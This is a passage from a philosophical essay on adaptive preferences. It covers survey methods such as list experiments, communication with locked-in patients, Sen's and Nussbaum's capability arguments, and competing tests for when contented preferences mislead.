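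None of this addresses rescaling. Kaiser and Lepinteur ask whether the steps are equal at a given time, and they treat comparability between people and over time as a separate concern. A woman's answers would pass their test if her steps were equal both before and after an accident, even if she afterwards gave a 7 to a level of satisfaction she would previously have rated 5.

### Answers people think are safe

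People may also know how satisfied they are but report something else. This is most likely when they depend on whoever will see the answer. Meyer, Drewniak and colleagues note in *Questioning the Questionnaire* that satisfaction ratings from nursing-home residents tend to be overly positive. A resident who sees the same staff every day has reasons to be polite, even if nobody has threatened her.

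Political scientists have studied the problem under authoritarian governments, where an honest answer can be dangerous. One of their main tools is the list experiment. To estimate support for a ruler, researchers might randomly divide 1,000 people into two groups of 500. Each person in the first group sees the names of three other public figures and says how many they support, but not which ones. The second group does the same with the ruler's name added to the list. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.9, the difference of 0.7 implies that 70% support the ruler. If 90% say they do when asked directly, about 20% of people appear to be hiding their opinion.

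The method protects most people because a count of 2 could refer to any two names, but an answer of 0 reveals that the person does not support the ruler. Someone who supports nobody on the list may say 1 to be safe, which makes the ruler look more popular than he is. Researchers therefore try to choose the other names so that few people support all of them or none of them.

Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues used lists of politicians to estimate support for Vladimir Putin in early 2015 (*Is Putin's popularity real?*, 2017). Their estimate was about 80%, within 10 points of the share who said they supported him when asked directly, and they concluded that most of his popularity was genuine.

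Results from China are quite different. In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used an online survey to compare direct and list versions of four common questions about support for the regime. Support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower in the list versions. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but estimates from the lists were between 50% and 70%.

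These gaps are large for list experiments. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020), Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed thirty years of list experiments on many topics and found that the gap was typically under 10 points.

Researchers disagree about how much of any gap is concealment. Frye and his colleagues had also tried lists with a harmless extra name, and the results suggested that lists can slightly understate support even when nobody has anything to hide. Their 2023 article, subtitled "a cautionary note", used surveys from late 2020 to mid-2022. List estimates in these surveys fell further below the direct answers than before, but the team could not tell how much of the gap came from fear and how much from a fault in the method.

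Careless answers may distort the list's estimate of support. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, and the difference of 0.5 makes it look as though half of them support the ruler. If real support is 90% and a fifth of people answer at random, the list will show 82%. Careless answers could therefore explain much of the gap in Russia in 2015, but they could not plausibly explain the 25-point gap in China, which would require more than 60% of people to have answered at random.

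List experiments are also imprecise. If 1,000 people answer a direct question and about 80% express support, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Splitting the same people between two lists would typically give a margin of about 11 points.

These studies don't show that people hide dissatisfaction with their own lives to the same extent. In most countries it is safer to admit to being unhappy than to criticise the government. In a prison or a care home, admitting to being unhappy is closer to criticising the people in charge, because they are responsible for nearly everything in a resident's life. Researchers could put a statement such as "I am satisfied with my life here" on a list, but they would learn only what share of a group agreed with it. They could not correct any one person's score or measure a recovery from 5 to 7. Respondents would also have to believe that the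 lists were anonymous, which they might not if their ruler, human or AI, ran the survey.

### Answers that come through someone else

Some people cannot answer without help, including many of the locked-in patients in the French survey. A helper may recite the alphabet while the patient blinks to choose each letter. The patient still decides what to say, but may hesitate to tell a wife or nurse that life is unbearable when she provides all the care. The answer cannot be anonymous if the helper has to read it to record it.

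In other arrangements, the helper may produce the answer, often without realising it. In 2009, newspapers around the world reported on Rom Houben, a Belgian man whom doctors had wrongly thought unconscious for 23 years. He seemed to be typing eloquent messages on a touchscreen while a speech therapist supported his hand. Steven Laureys, the neurologist who later worked on the locked-in survey, tested whether the messages were Houben's by showing him things while the therapist was out of the room. When she came back, the typing did not identify them, which showed that the messages had not come from Houben.

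Whenever someone speaks for a patient, an interviewer can run a similar check by asking questions whose answers the patient knows and the helper doesn't. This can show that the words are the patient's own, but not that the patient feels free to complain.

People in a completely locked-in state cannot move even their eyes, so they cannot answer questions by blinking. In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* that they had communicated with four such patients, all with ALS. They used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain while the patients thought "yes" or "no". On questions with known answers, the system was apparently right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked whether they were happy, the patients repeatedly seemed to answer yes.

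The result attracted wide attention as evidence that people could be content even in the most extreme paralysis. Then the computer scientist Martin Spüler reanalysed the data and found no sign that the system could distinguish yes from no answers. The German Research Foundation investigated and concluded that the researchers had committed scientific misconduct, which they disputed. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in December 2019.

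If Spüler was right, the system would have produced a yes about half the time, whatever the patients were thinking. Even at the claimed accuracy, an unhappy patient asked once whether they were happy would have appeared to say yes 30% of the time. The study therefore gives no evidence about whether these patients were content.

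## Sen's and Nussbaum's case against judging welfare by contentment

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum would not conclude from the resident's satisfaction score of 8 out of 10 alone that she was well off in the closed institution, even if the score were free of distortion and she really was that content. People can become content by giving up on things they badly need, and an accurate measure of their contentment will then miss what they lack.

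### Sen's argument in four steps

Sen made an early version of the argument in *Equality of What?*, his 1979 Tanner Lecture. He imagined a disabled man who gains less happiness than other people from any extra money. A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of happiness, would therefore give him less than others. Someone who wanted everyone to be equally happy would give him more, but only if he was less happy than others. Sen then supposed that the man was no less happy than others, perhaps because he had a jolly temperament, low aspirations or a belief in reward after death. Neither approach then gives any reason to help him. Comparing people's incomes and liberties, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, gives no reason to help him either, because he has as much of these as everyone else. Sen concluded that anyone who still thinks the man has a claim to help must be thinking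 of what he is unable to do. He called abilities such as moving about, getting enough food and taking part in community life "basic capabilities".

This example will not persuade someone who thinks a cheerful man needs no help. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, and again in a 1990 address that The New York Review of Books printed, gave a more general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

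1. People who have lived with deprivation for a long time tend to adjust their desires and pleasures to what seems possible.
2. A measure of their happiness, or of how far they get what they want, will therefore show much less deprivation than there is.
3. The deprivation matters all the same. It is bad to be hungry, ill, illiterate or subjugated, even for someone who has stopped minding.
4. So neither happiness nor satisfied desire can be the only guide to how well off people are, or to what a just society owes them.

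Whether deprived people lower their desires, and by how much, is an empirical question. How much wellbeing scores understate deprivation is also empirical, because it depends on how far people have got used to being deprived. But the claim that deprivation is bad even for people who don't mind it is a moral one, which surveys can't establish.

Sen argues that people adjust because there is little point in pining for what seems out of reach. His main example in 1990 was rural India, where women got less food and medical care than men. (He also compared Indian health surveys in which the people who complained least were not the healthiest.) He accepted that most of the rural women did not envy men or long for reform, which some people used as an argument against change. A similar argument was a common excuse for neglecting elementary education. At the 1981 census, only 41% of Indian adults,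 and 28% of women, could read and write, but illiterate people were said not to be acutely unhappy about it. Sen thought this might well be true, but people who cannot read also lose every other freedom that depends on reading, whether or not they mind.

Most of the evidence from disability and prison does not test the claim about lifelong deprivation, because it concerns people who lost their freedom, while many of the women Sen described had never been free. The claim is plausible, but Clark's review of research in poor countries found only limited support for it.

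The evidence on losses does support another of Sen's points, that a person can consistently value a thing and yet have learned to be happy without it. The colostomy patients were in this position, since their moods were close to normal but they would still have given up months of life for a cure. We can tell from the patients' own values that a happiness score misses this loss.

A loss is harder to show when people no longer want what they lack. Sen suspected that such people often still value it but have lost hope, and that the best guide is what they would value on "serious and fearless reflection". This standard still comes from the person, but nobody can observe it directly.

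Elsewhere Sen describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made satisfied, and asks whether we can really believe that this person is doing well. A hedonist can say yes, and add that the example is hard to judge fairly because overwork and illness usually hurt, so readers may be reacting to pain they can't help imagining.

A hedonist could also accept part of Sen's conclusion, that contentment is a poor guide to what people are owed, and still think it a good guide to how well their lives go. In the 1979 lecture, Sen pointed out that a woman can demand the same pay as men simply because she does the same work, without claiming that lower pay would reduce her wellbeing. Sen thought happiness was clearly one of the things that make a life good, but not the only one.

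### Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Nussbaum worked with Sen from 1986 and accepts most of this argument, but she develops it through the lives of particular women. One of them is Jayamma, a retired labourer in the south Indian state of Kerala, whose life Nussbaum describes in *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to *Women and Human Development* (2000).

For about 45 years, Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for eight hours a day. She balanced a plank on her head, stacked twenty bricks on it, walked quickly to the kiln and handed them over two at a time. She moved 500 to 700 bricks a day and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men usually moved on after a while to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter and less dangerous and paid up to twice as much. Employers never considered women for those jobs or let them learn the skills. Jayamma's husband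 spent most of his wages on tobacco, drink and meals out, so she supported the children and did all the housework as well. When she became too old for the kiln, officials refused her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, although they refused to support her.

According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not protest about her pay or think her husband's spending was wrong, but saw both as just the way things were. Nussbaum argues that a government that gave equal weight to all existing preferences would have to leave the kiln's wages unchanged, because Jayamma had accepted them.

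Jayamma may not have adapted as much as this suggests. *Feminism and International Development* also reports that she felt she had a bad deal but saw no way of changing it. She refused to become a servant, explaining that "your alliance is with a class that is your enemy", which suggests she had some idea of injustice. She may have been resigned, like the English prisoners who accepted their sentences but still resented them. If so, an observer who took her silence for contentment would be wrong, but might learn what she thought from an honest answer to a question about her pay.

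Nussbaum's clearer example is a group of women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but they had never known anything else and did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. The government then started a programme to make them more aware of their situation. By the time Nussbaum talked to them, they were demanding clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker, and were protecting their food from flies. When asked what had changed most, they said that they were "cleaner now".

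The women had also become much more discontented. If researchers had measured only satisfaction with living conditions, the programme might have looked like a failure, although they were pleased with the improvements and would not have gone back.

### Why adaptation alone does not show a loss

Nussbaum herself points out, in reply to Jon Elster, that adaptation isn't always bad for people. Elster distrusted any preference that people form by unconsciously adjusting to what they can get. But children who want to fly like birds soon drop the idea, and are probably better off. Nussbaum's own wish to be the best opera singer in the world is another example. A short man who gives up on professional basketball and decides that such a life is not for him has adapted in much the same way as the fox who decided that the grapes were sour.

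The basketball fan and a woman who accepts unequal pay may have gone through the same psychological process. We think that only the woman has lost something important because we already believe that people are entitled to fair pay but not to a career in professional sport. The argument therefore needs a standard of loss that doesn't depend on how the preference arose. Without one, finding out that the resident adapted to the institution weakens the evidence that she is well off but gives no evidence that she is badly off.

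Some desire theorists hope to get the standard from desires themselves, by correcting them for ignorance and error. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated reflection on the facts, free from other people's authority or values. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up poor during the Depression and still buys second-hand clothes and eats stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt thought that this exaggerated desire for money would fade if the man understood where it came from. Nussbaum objects that nobody can call a desire for money exaggerated without some view of how much money is worth wanting.

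Brandt could reply that he is only predicting which desires would fade. But then he has no guarantee that someone who accepts unfair pay would want equal pay after reflecting on the facts. If she still did not want it, she would count as satisfied under his theory.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Other philosophers have proposed tests to separate defective adapted preferences from harmless ones. Nussbaum instead states directly what people need. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and lists ten capabilities that it requires:

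1. living a life of normal length
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely and being safe from assault
4. using one's senses, imagination and thought
5. forming emotional attachments
6. practical reason, or planning one's own life
7. living with others and having their respect
8. living in relation to animals and nature
9. play
10. control over one's environment

On this account, a just society brings every citizen up to a minimum level of all ten capabilities, and cannot make up for neglecting one by providing more of another. The list gives Nussbaum a standard for judging loss, which the idea of adaptation alone could not provide. The kiln denied Jayamma an equal chance of better work, which is part of the tenth capability, so she had lost something whatever she thought about it.

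Control over one's environment has a political side and a material side. Politically, it means being able to take part effectively in the choices that govern one's life. A woman who has the vote but risks violence if she leaves the house lacks this capability. Materially, it means being able to own property and look for work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum gave property little prominence in earlier versions of her list of capabilities. She saw it as merely a means to other things, and she associated property rights with Americans who opposed redistribution. Women in India changed her mind, because many cared intensely about holding land in their own names. She came to think property helps people bargain and develop a sense of self.

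Nussbaum's case for political control depends more on what kind of beings people are. She calls them "active and striving beings", as opposed to a passive herd or flock, which a keeper can feed and protect very well without consulting it. People typically want control over their surroundings, and she thinks this is itself a reason to secure it for them.

The resident of the closed institution has no say in its rules, so on Nussbaum's account she is below the minimum, and better food would not make up for it. This shows only that she is the victim of an injustice, because Nussbaum presents the list as an account of what societies owe their citizens, not as a complete theory of the good life. But Nussbaum also claims that these capabilities are valuable whatever plan of life a person chooses. If that is true, the resident is also worse off for lacking one of them, though a hedonist would deny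 it.

### A fixed list or public reasoning

Sen has declined to draw up such a list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he argues against a single "fixed and final" list because people assess capabilities for many purposes, from measuring poverty to defining human rights, and need public discussion each time to decide which ones are relevant and how much each should count.

Nussbaum finds this too vague to be a guide to justice. Some freedoms conflict, as when rich people's freedom to make large political donations reduces the value of everyone else's vote. At a public discussion in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. Nussbaum answered that some freedoms, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment, are unjust by definition. She also warned against letting each society choose its own list, since many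 societies have treated women as second-class citizens and thought this was just.

This last point is a serious problem for Sen. If most women in a village do not long for reform, villagers who discuss it may endorse the way things are. Sen can reply that people learn about alternatives through discussion, and that the freedom he values includes the freedom to assess one's own situation. But people can use that freedom only if they have some education and are not afraid to speak. Sen therefore seems to need at least a short list of capabilities that people must have before anyone relies on what they decide.

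Nussbaum calls her list of capabilities open to revision and admits that there is no consensus on the item about animals and nature. Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on including it, while some South Asian participants thought it unimportant.

Sen and Nussbaum also differ over how much weight desire should still carry. For Sen, a desire can be evidence of what someone values, but it cannot make a thing valuable. He reasons that people normally want things because they value them, so "I value it because I want it" gets the order backwards.

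Nussbaum gives desire a slightly larger role. She thinks her list of capabilities should appeal to people who have considered it without fear or pressure, both because a political system that frustrates what people want is unlikely to last and because respecting people includes respecting their desires. If most people over a long period did not want these capabilities, she would still have some arguments for the list but would lose an important one.

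Nussbaum is especially impressed by changes that people do not want to reverse. Women who learn to read do not wish they were illiterate again, and those who have learned to stand up to domestic violence do not want to go back to putting up with it. This evidence is useful because these women have known both conditions. Nussbaum recognises that any political system could defend itself by pointing to desires it had produced. She answers that culture can weaken people's desires for food, health, mobility and the use of reason, but cannot remove them.

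That answer is more convincing for food than for political control. People keep getting hungry however often they are told to ignore it, but they can go for years without thinking about who makes the rules. Many of Nussbaum's examples also come from women's self-help groups, which presumably include few women who tried a new way of life and disliked it.

### The charge of paternalism

Some critics find it arrogant to tell contented people that they are deprived. The economist Robert Sugden makes a version of this objection to Sen. Sen is interested in the lives people "have reason to value", and if these differ from the lives people actually value, somebody else has to decide which reasons are good. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges that her list includes many things women have not wanted for themselves.

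Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. The Amish, a Christian group in the United States, believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics, so compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. But they can support everyone's right to vote, including their own. In the same way, the institution could unlock its door without making the resident leave.

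Course notes from Pomona College point out a problem with this reply. People who remain free to act on defective preferences may make the same choices as before. A woman who thinks she deserves less food than her husband may go on eating less when there is plenty for both. Nussbaum accepts that people will sometimes choose badly. She expects education, equal respect and physical security to improve their preferences indirectly, and she would leave them free to choose even if this does not happen.

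The reply also works better for people who don't want to use an option than for people who don't want it to exist. When choosing basic political principles, Nussbaum would count a habitual preference for having one of the ten capabilities but not an equally habitual preference against having it. Suppose every resident of the institution voted to keep the door locked because they felt safer that way. Nussbaum would still protect each resident's option of leaving, much as a constitution protects religious freedom from majorities. She would overrule what the residents want now so that any of them could later choose to leave. That is a mild form of paternalism, but it would be hard to justify to residents who were sure they would never change their minds.

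### What happiness research adds

Happiness researchers can object that Sen and Nussbaum treat adaptation mainly as a distortion, when it is also one way people recover from misfortune. A paralysed man who finds new interests has done something good for himself, and discounting his happiness because he adapted would be perverse.

They can also question how much deprivation contentment hides. American fathers in custody and Australians with severe, lasting disabilities report low satisfaction, which suggests that satisfaction scores detect some deprivation. But the scores will understate it where people have partly adapted, and researchers cannot tell by how much from the scores alone.

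Teschl and Comim (2005), in *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*, compared the two literatures and concluded that adaptation can be good or bad, and that critics of adaptive preferences had taken a particularly narrow view of it. But they did not think this answered the criticism of happiness research. They suggested that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's measure of "objective happiness", which adds up momentary reports, might fit better with the capability approach.

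If someone rates her life highly because she has lowered her expectations, his measure could still show that she finds most of her days unpleasant. But it would not detect a problem if she had learned to enjoy her days without being able to read, own land or vote.

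## When an adapted preference is a defect and when it is not

Suppose a court sentenced a man to life in prison when he was 20. He is now 65. He works in the prison library, most of his friends live on his wing, and his parents died years ago. The parole board offers to release him, but he refuses because he prefers the life he has.

Many people would hesitate to take this refusal at face value, though it is hard to say what is wrong with it. The man knows prison far better than the board does, and everyone's preferences adapt to some extent. Philosophers have proposed several tests to tell defective adapted preferences from harmless ones. Some are based on how the preference arose, some on whether the person would endorse it on reflection, and some on what the person prefers. A few philosophers think it is a mistake to look for such a test at all.

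Writers on adaptive preferences don't all mean the same thing by a defect. Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) separates two meanings. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, so that she would be better off if she dropped it and got what she then wanted. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour has a preference that is adaptive only in the first sense, since he would be better off wanting the grapes and reaching them, but nobody owes him any. A kidnap victim who grows attached to her captor and does not want to escape has a preference that is adaptive in both senses.

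A preference can also have only the second problem. Sen cites a health survey taken in India in 1944, just after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were worse nourished. Begon, following Serene Khader, suggests that such women may have been rational. A mother who gives her food to her children may care more about them than about herself, or expect them to support her later. Accepting hunger might then be her best choice in the circumstances, but that would not justify giving widowers more health care than widows. The survey recorded only how the women rated their health, so we can only guess at their reasons. Still, the example shows why a theorist who sets aside someone's contentment when deciding what she is owed need not call her irrational.

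### Unconscious adjustment and character planning

Elster started the modern debate in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with a problem for utilitarians. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, then in his own view he loses nothing by being kept away from them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't get them. In the title chapter, Elster asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if the limits on their choices have already shaped those wants. In his preface to a later edition, the philosopher Richard Holton argues that if people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them equally, so a government couldn't use their satisfaction to choose between policies.

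Elster's test is how the preference changed. The fox's desire changes through what Elster calls a drive, a mechanism that works without his knowledge and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Stoics and Buddhists may also end up wanting only what they can have, but they do so deliberately because they think it is a better way to live. Elster calls this character planning and does not count it as a defect. The test works well for distinguishing prisoners who look alike from outside. One man finds after ten years that he has somehow stopped thinking about his old life. Another decides in his second year that he will be miserable unless he builds a life inside, so he starts building one. Only the first has an adaptive preference in Elster's sense.

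Elster also thinks character planning has limits. People who aim directly at some states fail to reach them, as insomniacs do when they try hard to fall asleep. A prisoner who tries to stop missing his family may likewise think of them more. Real prisoners probably reach contentment through a mixture of effort and unintended change, which makes them hard to sort into Elster's two groups.

A more serious problem is that people form most of their preferences unconsciously. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that hardly anyone deliberately cultivates a desire for food or sleep. If an unconscious origin were enough to make a preference defective, almost all preferences would be defective.

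Colburn's solution is to look for explanations that *must* stay hidden to work, which he calls covert influence. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience buys some at the interval. They believe they want ice cream because it is nice. Once they learn about the frames, they may still want it, but they will either have their own reason or see the desire as an unwelcome craving. In the same way, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them. For Colburn, being autonomous includes deciding for oneself what is valuable, and people under covert influence have not done that.

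The prisoner might tell the board that he has nobody outside and no idea how to live there. His preference would then pass the test, because he would be giving the true explanation for it himself. If he instead insists that free people are all miserable, and believes this only because he could not bear to think otherwise for 45 years, his preference fails. This seems a sensible way to distinguish the two cases, but it measures how far he has made up his own mind. In the first case, he may still be wrong about where he would be happier.

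A person can also adapt badly on purpose. A girl whose family will beat her if she studies might deliberately train herself to find books boring. She knows why she is doing it, so neither Elster nor Colburn can call the result covert, but most people would still say she has lost something.

### Endorsement, information and autonomy

Donald Bruckner argues that an adaptive preference is rational and worth pursuing if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if they never actually reflect on it. This test handles ordinary cases well, since people often come to love the food they grew up with and the careers that were open to them, and they rarely disown these tastes when they learn where they came from. Bruckner admits that he has not settled what kind of reflection counts. Calm reflection is not enough, because some people could calmly endorse preferences that contradict each other,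 but requiring full information about every alternative would be far too demanding.

Bruckner's theory faces an objection that the philosopher Marilyn Friedman raised against a similar theory of autonomy. Friedman imagines a woman raised to obey her husband who strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but who also wants not to have such disobedient desires. If she reflects, she will side with obedience. Yet her reluctance to wash the dishes seems more her own than her belief in obedience, because her upbringing instilled that belief. Asking her to reflect doesn't help if the standards she uses to judge her desires have also adapted.

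The philosopher L. W. Sumner addresses this with a stricter requirement. He holds that wellbeing is authentic happiness, meaning that a person's satisfaction with their life counts only if it is informed and autonomous. It is not informed if it depends on a false picture of their life, as when someone is happily married to a partner who secretly despises them. It is not autonomous if the values behind it come from manipulation or oppressive training. Friedman's obedient wife could be happy and well informed and still fail the autonomy condition.

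Sumner's theory relies mainly on the person's own judgement while explaining why a brainwashed person's judgement should carry less weight. One difficulty is that everyone's values come partly from other people. Parents who teach a daughter to be kind influence her at least as much as parents who teach her to be submissive. To call only the second upbringing oppressive, we seem to need a view about how people ought to treat girls, which is close to the substantive theory of justice that Nussbaum thought Elster lacked. Another difficulty is that finding someone's happiness inauthentic does not show that she is badly off, so an observer can no longer rely on her testimony but has nothing definite to replace it.

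The prisoner would probably meet Bruckner's standard if he had thought it over for a few weeks. Under Sumner's test, the board would first need to find out whether he has an accurate idea of life outside, perhaps by letting him visit some former prisoners. Because prison rewarded him for obedience for his whole adult life, the board would then have to ask where his values came from, and there may be no clear answer.

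### Conflict with basic flourishing

Khader's test for adaptive preferences includes a standard of what is good for people. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that we would expect to change if those conditions improved. A woman who thinks she deserves less food than her husband is an example if she would eat more once the people around her treated her as an equal.

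Khader uses a deliberately vague and minimal notion of flourishing, and she warns development workers about several ways to misapply it. They may assume that people want what they have chosen, when it was only the least bad option. They may also treat flourishing as a single quantity and so misread a trade-off. For example, a woman who puts up with poor health to keep her family's support may value her health highly but have no way to protect both. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation.

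The conditions in which a preference arose can help show whether it is a defect. Begon compares someone who enters a religious order and gives up material comforts with a woman in a patriarchal society who also wants very few of them. A test based only on what people want could not distinguish the two, but the person who entered the order had other options, knew about them and was under no pressure.

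The prisoner's case shows that the idea of a preference changing in better conditions is ambiguous. If he had spent his life free, he would almost certainly never have wanted to live in a prison. But if the state gave him a flat and a pension tomorrow, he might spend years wishing he could go back. A test based on how preferences would change after release would be least likely to find a defect in the people whom captivity has altered most deeply, which is surely the wrong result. Testing instead for what people would have wanted after a life in better conditions could count many harmless preferences as defects, because people would have grown up wanting other things in other circumstances. The requirement that the preference conflict with basic flourishing therefore has to be the main way of telling defects from harmless preferences.

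Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects to relying on such a standard at all. A state that adopts Nussbaum's list of capabilities may force nobody to use them, but it still declines to recognise as valuable any preference that rejects part of the list. Terlazzo considers this disrespectful in itself and thinks Khader's account has the same fault. She also accepts that it is hard to criticise injustices that the victims endorse without some notion of adaptive preferences, so she wants a better account of them.

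Begon tries to reduce the disrespect by requiring less of people. Nussbaum builds her list partly on the agreement of people whose preferences are reliable, but she seems to count preferences as reliable only if they favour what is on the list. Begon would instead ask whether a person actually had the opportunity when she formed her view of it. A woman who rejects earning her own living is a reliable witness if she has had a real chance to do so, but not otherwise. She doesn't have to value financial independence to count. Because Begon's test concerns only entitlements, it allows that a woman who never had the chance may still know perfectly well what is best for her.

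### Whether adaptation is the problem

Harriet Baber doubts that the standard examples involve deformed preferences. She argues that the deprived women in Nussbaum's examples don't prefer their lives to better ones. They make the best of poor options, and they are badly off because they can't have, or don't know about, lives they would like more. A theory that equates wellbeing with getting what one prefers can therefore explain why they are badly off without a list of objective goods. Khader objects that such a theory would oblige us to fulfil people's "deformed preferences". Baber (2017) replies in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that this objection rests on a questionable idea of what a preference is.

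Much of the evidence supports her. Jayamma, the colostomy patients and most of the Arizona prisoners who were coping best still minded what they lacked, even if their silence or contentment might have led an observer to think otherwise.

Baber also argues that people who really have acquired a taste for bad conditions are usually better off if they get what they now want, even though something else would have been better still. In other work, she suggests that wellbeing depends on possible preferences as well as actual ones, so a situation is better for someone if it would also satisfy many of the other preferences she could easily have had. On this view, the shopkeeper who is free to move has an advantage over the contented resident who is not, even if neither wants to go anywhere. A traditional desire theorist will wonder why the resident would benefit from being able to satisfy a desire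 she doesn't have. Baber's view brings preference theory much closer to Sen's position, and some of the disagreement between Baber and Sen may be about labels.

Dale Dorsey makes a broader criticism. He accepts that some adapted preferences are bad guides to a person's good, but denies that adaptation is ever the reason. Suppose a woman wants to stay with a violent husband because she wrongly believes that she could not support herself. Another woman might hold the same false belief without ever having adjusted her wants to her options, and her preference would be just as poor a guide. If the problem with the first woman's preference is ignorance, fear, or the violence itself, calling the preference adaptive explains nothing further.

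This seems right as an explanation, but adaptation can still be useful as evidence. An inspector who learns that the residents of a care home have stopped asking to go out has a reason to look more closely, even if the problem turns out to be that the staff frighten them. The danger is that people will call a preference adapted and look no further. The law review article *Hedonic Damages and Disability* notes that the theory doesn't require discarding all adapted preferences, but that writers have nearly always used it to argue for disregarding what people want.

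### Barnes on disability

That danger has caused the most argument in the case of disability. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability does not by itself make a person's life better or worse. She explains in *Precis of The Minority Body* that this is compatible with disability often or even always causing some harm, since being disabled may be bad for one part of a person's life and good for another. Barnes calls her position a "mere-difference" view. She opposes "bad-difference" views, which hold that disability would still tend to make people's lives worse in a society that fully accepted and accommodated them.

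Barnes relies heavily on testimony from disabled people who say they value being disabled. This is a stronger claim than rating one's life highly, since someone can do that and still want a cure. Critics reply that these people have merely adapted.

Barnes sets Elster's test aside because few of anybody's preferences would pass it. She concentrates on the view she finds in Sen and Nussbaum, that a preference is adaptive if people formed it because their options were limited and it is for something worse than the alternative. Limited options alone don't make a preference adaptive, since every body limits what a person can do. Men cannot become pregnant, but nobody concludes that a man who likes being a man has an adaptive preference. So the claim that disabled people who like being disabled have adaptive preferences depends on being disabled being worse than not being disabled, which is what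 the two sides disagree about. Barnes adds that dismissing what disabled people say is often a "testimonial injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving people too little credence because they belong to a stigmatised group.

Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo, who admired the book in their review, think the second argument also applies to Barnes. If critics cannot assume that disability is bad in order to dismiss the testimony, Barnes cannot assume that it is neutral in order to rely on it, so the testimony would support neither side.

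The philosopher Yancey suggests a way out of this stalemate in a paper arguing that we should trust people about anything they are in a position to know, unless we know of a specific reason to doubt them. People are normally in the best position to know the subjective side of their own wellbeing. We don't usually ask someone to prove her situation is good before we believe she is happy in it. So the mere possibility that a disabled person has adapted does not shift the burden of proof.

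That principle works better for some statements than for others. In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) is more willing to take people's word that they are happy than that they would be no better off otherwise. A woman who has been deaf from birth knows how her life feels, but she has never experienced life as a hearing person, just as a hearing person has never experienced life as she has. Asking people who have lived both ways does not settle the matter, because current and former colostomy patients valued life with a colostomy very differently.

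Campbell and Stramondo also point out that becoming disabled usually has large transition costs and no matching benefits, which fits the sharp initial falls in the panel surveys. Because of them, disabled people would probably have somewhat lower wellbeing on average even in an ideal society, although the reviewers think Barnes can accept this and keep her main claim.

Begon responds by separating two kinds of disability. She argues that deaf and blind people can have every central capability, since they use their senses and imagination in different ways, and that what they do lack is mostly the fault of societies designed for others. Severe paralysis and chronic pain are different because, with present technology, they take away central capabilities in any society. A locked-in patient who is content may therefore be right about his own life, but his contentment is not evidence that mobility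 is unimportant for justice. Begon accepts the awkward consequence that if a society removed every social disadvantage of deafness, its deaf members would not be entitled to a cure, and she expects many of them to object.

In her review of Barnes's book, Begon (2018) adds that refusing ever to diagnose adaptive preferences also does harm. If mistreated people do not see that anyone has wronged them, nobody complains, and they may get no redress.

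### The contented prisoner

Barnes's arguments for trusting disabled people apply surprisingly well to the prisoner. Laws and other people limit everyone's options, much as bodies do, so the limits on his options prove little about whether his preference is defective. A critic who calls his preference adaptive because prison is bad for him is assuming something the prisoner denies. Prisoners are also stigmatised, and officials often disbelieve them. Anyone who trusts the disabled person but not the prisoner needs to identify a difference between them.

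One obvious way to judge whether an adapted preference is a defect is to ask whether injustice shaped it. According to Begon, Barnes argued in 2009 that we may distrust preferences shaped by social wrongs, such as those of kidnap victims and abused spouses, but not preferences that arise from a person's own characteristics. Barnes counted disability, sex and sexuality among these characteristics. Begon thinks the distinction is misleading because disability is partly social and because people can lack central capabilities for social or personal reasons.

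Suppose two men have each served 45 years in the same prison and refuse release in the same words, but one was guilty and fairly sentenced, while the other was innocent. Because his imprisonment was unjust, the state owes the innocent man his freedom and compensation whatever he says he wants. But the injustice makes staying worse for him than for the guilty man only if being a victim of injustice is bad for a person apart from its effects. So injustice is mainly a reason to set a preference aside when deciding what people are owed.

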